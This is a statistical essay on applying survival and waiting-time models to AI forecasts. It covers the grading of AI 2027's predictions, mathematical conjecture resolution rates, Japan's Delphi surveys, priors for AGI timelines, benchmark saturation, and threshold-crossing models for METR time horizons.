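*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared it with actual progress in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The pace is the inverse of the stretching factor in an accelerated failure time model, so a pace of 0.65 means events take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario. The February grading likewise stretched the rest of the scenario, which moved the step from full coding automation to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, before any allowance for slower growth in computing power.

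Open questions matter little here because most of the graded predictions concern quantities, such as revenue, that have a value on any day. The choice of predictions matters much more. Of the 15 in the February grading, seven were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The mean pace across all 15 is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The graders preferred to average over categories, which gives 0.58 to 0.66, because they thought computing power was less informative about when AI would reach new capabilities.

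The result could also depend on which forecast was used for comparison. The length of coding tasks that AI could do was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecasting model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published with the scenario, which contained an error.

The estimate then rose during 2026. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that new data put the pace at about 0.75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the August increase may be because they removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the list. One of these was that SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by then, but it had reached only 74.5%. Removing old predictions is reasonable for tracking current progress, but it means the August range is not directly comparable with the February figure.

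In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one part of the scenario was ahead of schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If so, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That estimate measures how quickly one company's research is accelerating, while the earlier figures compare the levels that various quantities had reached. Progress could therefore be behind the scenario on most of those quantities but ahead of it on acceleration.

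A pace below 1 also doesn't show that the writers overestimated how fast AI would progress. According to a note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) after publication, 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and their medians were somewhat later, so they thought the world would probably move more slowly than the scenario. A fair test would compare events with their medians, and the result could be close to 1 or above it. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. They became later during 2025, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

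### Scoring forecasts for 2026 before the year is over

Todd published a scoring of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 or for 2030, so those questions were still open.

Scoring such questions early can produce the same bias as dropping open ones. The best score on a benchmark never goes down, so a forecast for 31 December can be proved too low on any day of the year, but too high only on the last day. The forecasts that had already failed by October had therefore all predicted too little progress.

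The largest misses do not depend on the forecasts that are still undecided, and waiting until December would not change them. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July.

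A count of errors is less reliable, because forecasts that are still open can become errors later. Of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored, two had missed, both by being too slow, and three were still within their intervals. One of those three was a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, which Todd thought might prove too high. The October count of two slow errors and no fast ones could therefore become two to one by January. Questions whose dates have already passed are a useful check because early scoring can't affect them. On one of these, most forecasters had expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, so they were too slow there as well.

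The leaders of AI companies were the main exception. Todd found that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months, a stretching factor of one to three. Forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on the economy or employment by now. As in the tournament, the clearest underestimates concern benchmarks and company revenue.

The three recent scorings overlap, so they don't independently confirm each other. Epoch AI and Todd both include FrontierMath, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project both include SWE-bench Verified, and all three include fast revenue growth at the same few companies. They also all cover the same period of fast progress, from 2025 to 2026, while the 2021 Metaculus questions covered an earlier period in which fewer events happened than forecasters expected.

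In Todd's most dramatic example, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median year of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. With a constant hazard and a median of 30 years, the chance of a solution that early is about 4%. If a survey contained 30 milestones with the same forecast, we would expect about 1.2 of them to arrive in that time even if every forecast were correct. How surprising the early solution is therefore depends on how many similar milestones the researchers forecast and how many are still open.

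## Long records of open problems in mathematics and technology

AI Impacts ran its first large survey of AI researchers only ten years ago, so its surveys are too recent to test how a waiting-time model performs over several decades. Mathematicians, by contrast, have for centuries proposed conjectures, which are statements they believe but cannot yet prove, and the years of proposal and proof are usually known. Japan's government has also surveyed experts about future technologies since 1970, and researchers have since checked which of those technologies arrived.

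### A half-life for conjectures

In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded the dates when each was proposed and, if applicable, resolved. It updated the list in 2020 and drew a Kaplan-Meier curve. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that an exponential with a half-life of 117 years fits that curve closely. This half-life implies a constant hazard of (ln 2)/117 = 0.0059 a year, or about 1 in 170.

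The fit is rougher than it looks. A spreadsheet function fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the survival curve, weighting all points equally, even late ones based on very few conjectures. The fit excludes the last point, at 750 years, because survival there is zero and zero has no logarithm.

Bergal also lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make progress look too fast. But conjectures also become famous by being hard, which would make progress look too slow. A conjecture that somebody proves after two years rarely becomes well known as a conjecture. This is another case of delayed entry, because a conjecture gets onto the list only by being notable in 2014, so its earlier years were not a fair period of observation.

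A less biased estimate would use only the conjectures that were open in 2014 and count how many were resolved by 2020. However, it would be very imprecise, because with 100 open conjectures and an annual hazard of 0.0059, we would expect only about 3.5 to be resolved in six years.

### A growing field hides long waits

The P versus NP problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that it had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They based the estimate on how long 18 solved problems had stayed open, and a reader soon objected that they had ignored the unsolved ones.

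Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were open. They also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years, roughly in step with the world's population. This growth makes long waits harder to study, because most conjectures are young and few have existed long enough to show one.

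Let a be the growth rate and f(τ) the density of the true waiting time. The waiting times of the solved conjectures then follow a density proportional to

f(τ) · exp(−aτ)

If the true hazard is a constant λ, the times to solution of the solved conjectures follow an exponential distribution with rate λ + a. With λ = 0.01 and a = 0.02, the solved conjectures would have taken 33 years on average, although the true average is 100 years. Because of this surprisingly-early bias, an analyst who looked only at solved problems would estimate a hazard three times too high.

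Under the same assumptions, the ratio of solved to open conjectures is λ/a, or 0.5 for these values. In Hisano and Sornette's simulations, a hazard of 0.01 a year gave a good fit to the target of 42 solved and 80 open conjectures, a ratio of 0.53. The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. If the number of new conjectures had grown by 3% a year, a ratio of 0.53 would imply a hazard of about 0.016.

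The list also appears to be incomplete. With 2% growth, the number of open conjectures should fall by at least 2% for each extra year of age, even if nobody solves any. The actual number falls more slowly, so Hisano and Sornette concluded that many conjectures with shorter waits were missing. When they dropped all waits under 20 years, the data fit the expected pattern, except for the four longest waits.

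They tried four families of distributions for the true waiting time and could not tell which fitted best. They chose the exponential because it was the simplest, but warned that they had too little data, and that mathematics had changed too much, to draw a meaningful conclusion. Their hazard of 0.01 is 1.7 times the AI Impacts figure, although both are based on Wikipedia.

They nevertheless gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They say this allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but it equals the probability given by a constant annual hazard of 0.01 over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024: 1 − exp(−0.53) = 0.41. By January 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same hazard gives only an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining 12. Not conditioning on the time already survived more than triples the probability.

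### A test of Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession is a simpler way to forecast an event that has not happened yet. After n trials without a success, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year is a trial, a conjecture that has been open for n years has a k/(n + k + 1) chance of being settled within k years. Over three years, that is 12.5% for a 20-year-old conjecture and 1.9% for a 150-year-old one. The hazard falls as the conjecture ages, whereas the exponential models keep it constant.

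In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, on the blog Measure is unceasing, Nuño Sempere listed 206 open conjectures and the years they were proposed. To set up the test, Sempere simulated how many would be resolved if the rule were right, and got 90% intervals of 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten.

This design handles delayed entry correctly. Sempere's instructions are to remove any conjecture that turns out to have been solved before November 2022, not to count it as a success. Every remaining conjecture is therefore open when observation starts, and its age affects only the forecast.

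The two constant hazards predict fewer solutions for the same list. The AI Impacts rate implies 3.6 solutions in three years and 12 in ten, and Hisano and Sornette's rate implies 6 and 20. The three-year count might not distinguish these models from Laplace's rule, but the ten-year count probably would. The three-year check was due around the end of 2025, but no result appears to have been published.

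Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on the length of a trial, a flaw that Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* aims to fix. For a new problem, yearly trials give a 50% chance of success in the first year, and monthly trials give 92%. The difference almost disappears for older problems. After 20 years without a solution, the chances for the next year are 4.5% and 4.7%, so the flaw has little effect on Sempere's test.

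### Mathematics in 2026

None of these models accounts for a change in who or what is solving the problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), had been open for 167 years when Levent Alpöge released the Claude-assisted proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who checked the proof's steps also confirmed that the formal statement is correct.

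With a half-life of 117 years, 37% of conjectures stay open for more than 167 years, so a wait that long is not surprising in itself. It is surprising that solutions to two Millennium Prize Problems came so close together. Williams reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

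Six prize problems were open in 2025. The chance of two or more being solved in a given year is about 1 in 1,900 at the AI Impacts rate and about 1 in 700 at Hisano and Sornette's rate. Both figures make such a year look somewhat more surprising than it is, because nobody picked 2026 in advance and the calculation treats the solutions as independent. They are still small enough that an unchanged hazard is very hard to believe.

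There is also direct evidence of a change in how mathematicians work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Not all 377 need be famous conjectures, but the number suggests a new source of solutions. A natural model adds a second hazard to the old one:

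h(t) = h_human(t) + h_AI(t)

Records up to 2020 can help estimate the human term. They contain essentially no information about the AI term, however many centuries they cover.

A calendar-time covariate could not have predicted the change. If the analyst had let the hazard grow by 2% a year, in line with the number of mathematicians, the AI Impacts rate would have risen only from 0.0059 in 2020 to 0.0067 in 2026. A measure of AI's mathematical ability would not have helped either, because it would have been near zero for every conjecture in the historical data, so the analyst could not have estimated its effect.

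A calendar covariate would work well for measuring a jump in the hazard after it has happened. Suppose an analyst follows 200 open conjectures, expects 1.2 solutions a year and sees 12 in 2026. A separate term for that year would put the hazard at about ten times its old level, with a 95% interval from 5 to 18 if the solutions are independent. One year of data would be enough to detect the jump, but not to show whether the hazard will be even higher in 2027.

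Expert forecasts can include information that historical waiting times lack, but these forecasts included little of it, at least for the near term. The table compares LEAP's median forecasts from 2025 with the chance, at the AI Impacts rate, that anyone would solve at least one of the six prize problems.

| By the end of | LEAP experts: AI solves one or substantially assists | AI Impacts rate: anyone solves one |
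|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% |
| 2030 | 20% | 17% |
| 2040 | 60% | 42% |

The experts expected AI to have a large effect eventually, but their probabilities for 2027 and 2030 were barely above the historical rate for solutions of any kind.

Because of AI, Sempere's list will no longer test what it was meant to test. If more than 24 of its conjectures are resolved by late 2027, Laplace's rule will have failed as a forecast, but it could still have been a fair description of mathematics before AI.

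### Japan's technology surveys

Japan's surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The surveys look up to 30 years ahead. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how many topics from the first five surveys, held between 1970 and 1991, had been realized about 20 years later.

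| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Following every survey for about the same time avoids most of the bias from open questions, but whether technology appears to have slowed relative to the experts' lists still depends on what counts as an event. If only full realisation counts, the average yearly hazard fell by about two thirds, from 0.016 for the first survey to 0.005 for the fifth. If partial realisation counts as well, it rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.057.

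In a newer study, *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026) determined whether 167 transport topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001 had been realised. The topics ranged from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles. Only 25% of 647 observations had been realised, according to HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. Because there are nearly four observations per topic, the study has far fewer independent cases than 647.

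HSE University describes the 25% as the forecasts' accuracy, which is too harsh because it counts every unrealised forecast as a failure. A topic from 2001 with a 30-year horizon is not due until 2031 and should count as right-censored until then. If the forecast dates are medians, half of all events should happen after their dates even when the forecasts are correct, so 100% is the wrong benchmark even for topics whose dates have passed.

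A realisation rate is more informative when reported with the forecast dates and the length of follow-up. Suppose experts forecast a median of 15 years for each of 100 topics, and 25 had arrived after 25 years. With a constant hazard, 69 should have arrived by then. The 25 arrivals imply a median of about 60 years, four times the forecast. If the experts had forecast a median of 60 years, the same 25 arrivals would have matched their forecasts.

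The release also reports that accuracy fell from 26.4% in the first round of questions to 23.4% in the second, which Maibakh takes as a challenge to the idea that repeated rounds improve forecasts. If the observations are split about evenly between rounds, the difference is less than one standard error, even when every observation is treated as independent. The evidence that the second round reduced accuracy is therefore weak, although there is no sign that it helped.

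Forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle stages of development, when companies first put them to practical use. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that many such technologies fail for economic reasons, and that experts find it hard to tell which of several similar solutions will win. Battery cars, for example, pulled ahead of hydrogen cars. In a survival model, one technology's success can be a competing risk for another, and treating the loser as an ordinary censored case would overstate its prospects.

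### One milestone and no event

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single milestone that has not been reached, so its Kaplan-Meier curve would be a flat line at 1. Dividing zero events by the years of waiting gives a hazard of zero, which is not a sensible forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, avoids this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution representing beliefs before the waiting began.

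Davidson treats each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. The prior has two settings. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how firmly the prior holds to that value. After n failed trials, the expected chance of success in the next one is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

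With Davidson's central value of N = 300 and v = 1, the n = 64 failures by the end of 2020 give a chance of success in 2021 of 1/364, or 0.27%. When v = 1, the chance of success within the next k years is k/(N + n + k − 1), which is 16/379, or 4.2%, for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

The formula resembles the constant-hazard estimate used for the five invented questions, which divided events by years of observation. The prior adds v imaginary successes and vN imaginary years. With d real events in n years of observation, the estimate would be (v + d)/(vN + n). For AGI, d is zero, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

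| First-trial probability | Prior chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 98% | 0.52% |

The middle column shows that 64 years without AGI is strong evidence against Laplace's rule, which gave that outcome only a 1.5% chance, but does little to distinguish between smaller priors. A prior of 1/3000 gave the outcome a probability only 1.2 times as high as a prior of 1/300 did, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of eight. Davidson thinks a value outside the range from 1/50 to 1/3000 would be hard to justify, and within that range the forecast varies by a factor of more than 20.

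Changing v, the number of virtual successes, affects the forecast less. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the forecast from 8.9% to 6.4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the probability starts at 1/100 and 100 failures follow. The probability falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

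To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with other kinds of achievement. One comparison used 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and eventually did, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list contains only successes, Davidson adjusted for the selection and took 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Another comparison used the AI Impacts conjectures and gave 1/170. Davidson considered the conjecture data the best of any comparison but also the least relevant, since proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

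The forecast also depends on how a trial is defined. If each trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI, the central forecast for 2036 doubles to 8%. If trials are based on the computing power used for the largest AI systems, it is 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many more trials than an equal number of past years. Measuring time by these quantities instead of calendar years can capture faster progress that comes from more effort. An analyst could do the same for mathematics by counting the work that AI systems do.

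A reader of a LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, which would make the method useless. Davidson's partial answer is that, with v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within N − 1 trials, so a forecaster can choose a median instead of imagining a first attempt. The method can then be coherent without literal trials, but choosing the median is still a judgement that the data barely constrain.

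The framework also leaves out how capable AI systems have become. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its short-range forecasts too high, because AI was still far from AGI. Now the omission seems to make its forecasts too low. If 2026 ends without AGI, six more years counted as failures lower the central calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, whatever AI systems achieved in those years. The same settings give 6% for 2050, while the LEAP experts' answers from spring 2026 imply roughly 40%.

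## Audits of AI measurement, and models that use the scores themselves

Many AI milestones are thresholds on a benchmark, and their dates depend on the version of the test and on who ran it, whereas mathematicians can usually date a proof to within a few days. A time-to-event model needs the event to mean the same thing for every question and in every year. Two studies from 2026 show how often the public record of AI progress doesn't meet this requirement.

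### An event-based forecast that became an audit

Costa (2026) set out to build an event-based forecast of AI milestones, but the public record did not support one without strong extra assumptions. The resulting paper, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, is an audit of that record. It covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026. Costa selected the systems partly because the planned forecast needed their data, so the audit's percentages describe this sample, not the whole field.

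The planned forecast was to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. Costa found compute estimates for 43 systems. A METR time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes half the time, was available for 26 systems. Only seven systems had both. Developers of closed systems rarely publish their training compute, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a METR time horizon.

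This gap rules out most compute-based forecasts but has little effect on a Cox analysis of milestones, because a Cox model with a human forecast as its covariate doesn't use compute. The gap would matter only if the analyst added compute as a covariate or used it in place of calendar time.

A more general problem is that 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR. That count matches two time horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems. A flaw in METR's tasks could therefore shift the dates of many milestones together. A shift that kept the milestones in the same order would hardly affect the coefficient in a Cox model if every question relied on METR. But if only some did, their milestones would all seem early or late compared with the rest, regardless of the forecasts. A frailty term for the measuring organisation could absorb part of this effect. The 73.2%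 may overstate how concentrated sources are in the field as a whole, because Costa was looking for time horizons in particular.

Changes of benchmark version cause the most serious problems, because they change the event being forecast. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1, adding tasks and changing or removing others that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored (METR, 2026). The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But when Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions, each doubling of the old horizon went with a 2.3-fold increase in the new one. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the two versions differ only by a constant factor.

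Suppose both versions put the best model at one hour today, and the horizon doubles every six months on the old version. The best model then reaches eight hours after 18 months on the old version and after about 15 on the new one. Across Costa's interval, the figure for the new version ranges from 13 months to almost 18. Seven systems are too few for a more exact estimate. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems. METR re-estimated 14 models for the new version, so a comparison with twice as many systems should already be possible.

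The size of the change can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 in plain percentages but 0.976 on the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. (The two tests differ in content as well as difficulty, so Costa treats this comparison as a stress test.)

Question writers can avoid the problem by specifying which version counts, as long as somebody keeps running it. If nobody does, the analyst faces an informative withdrawal, as with SWE-bench Verified. A prize-winning proof or a product launch has no version number, but people can still disagree about whether it meets the criteria, as they did over the tasks in the 2016 survey.

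### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Developers tend to replace a benchmark when it stops showing which model is better. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, called saturation, in 60 text-based benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, and defined a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high.

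A Bayesian regression related the index to each benchmark's age, number of test items, popularity and design. The most consistent effects were that older benchmarks were more saturated and those with more items were less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice also made no clear difference. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

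Test size affects the index partly through the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the models are unchanged. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2% and the index was 0.92. With 50,000 problems and the same scores, the index would be 0.42.

The formula also reduces the influence of size by using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. With the ordinary standard error, the index for MATH-500 would be only 0.14. Akhtar and colleagues tested this change on all 60 benchmarks. The ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The day on which a benchmark "became saturated" therefore depends on a choice in the formula, which is a much bigger problem for dating events than for comparing benchmarks.

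A benchmark can also be saturated before models have mastered the task. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 when the best models scored about 79% on it. Saturation, unlike a proof, is reversible, because a new model could pull ahead and bring the index down.

### Saturation as a waiting time

The study assessed each benchmark once, which produces what statisticians call current-status data. The analyst knows each case's age and whether the event has happened, but not when it happened. If saturation were permanent, the 29 saturated benchmarks would be left-censored and the other 31 right-censored.

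The regression treats a benchmark's age as one of several predictors of saturation. But even if every benchmark had the same constant hazard of saturating, a higher share of old benchmarks would be saturated because they have had more time. A time-to-event model would treat saturation as a waiting time, with age as the time axis. The number of items or the use of experts would be a covariate that raises or lowers the hazard, and the coefficients would show which designs take longer to saturate.

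In the study, the saturated share was only somewhat higher among older benchmarks, at 54.5% for those over five years old compared with 42.9% for those up to two years old. If the younger group was typically one year old and the hazard was constant, about 94% should have been saturated after five years. Newer benchmarks may saturate faster than older ones did, or some benchmarks may be very hard to saturate. Selection could also explain the pattern, because most benchmarks in the sample came from developers' reports since 2022, and those that saturated early may have dropped out of use before then. One snapshot can't separate these explanations, since a benchmark's age is determined by its release date.

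Akhtar and colleagues call for continuous-time leaderboard data. Such dated score histories would let an analyst define the event as the first time the index stayed above 0.7 for, say, six months. The analyst could also compare benchmarks from different years at the same age and observe each one from its release, including those that developers later abandoned.

### Following the score towards the milestone

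Score histories also make it possible to use threshold-crossing models, which track the score itself and define the event as the moment when it first reaches the target. A Cox model instead records an open question as time without an event, so two questions with the same forecast and opening date count the same even if AI has reached 95% of the target score on one and 10% on the other. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews threshold-crossing models. Researchers have used them to study machine wear, the progress of AIDS and the length of strikes. For strikes, the equivalent of the score is the distance between the positions of management and workers.

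The simplest version is a random walk with drift. Let x₀ be today's score, b the target and d = b − x₀ the distance left. The score at time t is

X(t) = x₀ + μt + σW(t)

where μ is the average gain per year, σ sets the size of the random variation and W is standard Brownian motion, whose value at time t has mean 0 and variance t. Let T be the first time at which X reaches b. At that moment the distance covered is exactly d, so

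d = μT + σW(T)

If μ is positive, W(T) has mean zero, which gives E(T) = d/μ. The mean of W(T)² is E(T). Since μT − d = −σW(T), squaring both sides and averaging gives μ²Var(T) = σ²E(T). Therefore

E(T) = d/μ and Var(T) = σ²d/μ³

The full distribution takes one more step. Some paths that end below the target have already touched it, and the analyst has to remove them. A mirror-image walk that starts at b + d, with the right weight, does this. Write n(x; m, v) for the normal density with mean m and variance v. The density of being at score x at time t without having reached the target is

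p(x, t) = n(x; x₀ + μt, σ²t) − exp(2μd/σ²) · n(x; x₀ + 2d + μt, σ²t)

The two terms cancel at x = b, as they must. Adding up the density over all scores below b gives the survival function, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

S(t) = Φ((d − μt)/(σ√t)) − exp(2μd/σ²) · Φ(−(d + μt)/(σ√t))

This waiting time has an inverse Gaussian distribution. *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same distribution, with parameters d/μ and (d/σ)².

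Suppose a benchmark score has 14 points to go, gains 14 points a year and has noise of 5 points per square-root year. The mean wait is 14/14 = 1 year. The variance is 25 × 14/14³ = 0.128, so the standard deviation is 0.36 years. The table compares this model with a constant hazard that has the same mean.

| Time from now | Reached, threshold model | Reached, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 39% |
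| 1 year | 57% | 63% |
| 18 months | 91% | 78% |
| 2 years | 99% | 86% |

Knowing the score makes the forecast much narrower. If the target is 80 points and the other settings stay the same, the mean wait is three and a half months for a question at 76 points (95% of the target) and just over five years for one at 8 points (10%). An open question contributes p(x, t), which includes its latest score, to the likelihood instead of only S(t).

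The model can also allow for milestones that never arrive. If scores drift away from the target, the chance of ever reaching it is exp(−2d|μ|/σ²). With 14 points to go, the same noise and an average loss of one point a year, the chance is 33%. The best score so far never falls, so an analyst who uses it might prefer the gamma process that Lee and Whitmore describe, in which the score can only rise.

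### How much the trend and the scale matter

The standard deviation of 0.36 years applies only if the analyst knows the drift exactly. In practice the analyst has to estimate it from past scores, and the best estimate in this model is the total gain divided by the total time. After two years of scores, its standard error is 5/√2 = 3.5 points a year, however many models were tested in between. The 95% interval for the drift is then about 7 to 21 points a year, so the mean wait could be anywhere from eight months to two years. Many benchmarks saturate before they have enough years of scores to narrow this range.

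The drift may also change. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) grouped 1,079 series of best results in language and vision by shape. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 rose early and then plateaued, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. A model with constant drift suits only the first group, 43% of the series. It would forecast dates that are too early for benchmarks on a plateau and too late for those about to jump.

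The choice of scale can matter just as much. Suppose the best score rose from 66% to 80% last year and the target is 94%. In percentage points, the target is one year away. On the logit scale, last year's gain was 0.72 and the remaining distance is 1.37, so the mean wait is 1.9 years. The logit scale allows for the last few points being harder to gain, though not necessarily by the right amount.

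METR's time horizon has no upper limit, which makes it attractive for a threshold model. A milestone such as "a 100-hour horizon" is a fixed distance away in doublings, and the historical trend gives the drift. This works only if each doubling is about equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems.

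METR's usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be a curve. They estimated each system's ability and each task's difficulty together, using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than a linear model on all 12 measures they used, with most of the improvement coming from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

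An analyst who measured the drift while models were crossing the flat region would have expected the next tenfold increase too soon. The correction matters little for the strongest recent systems, for which the curved and straight-line models nearly agree, but it could matter again for future milestones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same straight line. If they don't, an analyst who knows how fast ability is rising still won't know how much ability a 100-hour horizon requires.

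Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and METR's method does not assume it, because the horizons are estimated without using release dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, likewise found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizon estimates were less certain. Allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, as on METR's original chart, a factor of 2.3 moves a milestone's date by almost five months. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast about 2030 but too large for deciding whether a milestone arrived before a deadline.

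These uncertainties grow as models approach the top of the test. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. Milestones that demand very high reliability may be impossible to measure. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) warns that if faulty tasks capped scores at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. A threshold model would then be forecasting when AI will reach a score that is unattainable on the test.

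METR has since changed its tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help locate distant milestones, but an analyst will have to link the new results to the old ones before combining them in a single trend.

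### Threshold models and Cox-type pooling compared

| | Cox-type pooling | Threshold-crossing model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Opening date, forecast and outcome for each question, with a dozen or more independent events | Several years of scores on one scale; no events are necessary |
| Milestones covered | Any with a dated test | Only those defined by a score |
| What an open question adds | Time without an event | Time without an event, and the distance left |
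| Likely failures | Milestones that move together, informative withdrawals, a baseline that changes after the cut-off | A wrong scale, a change in drift, a new test version, faulty items that cap the score |

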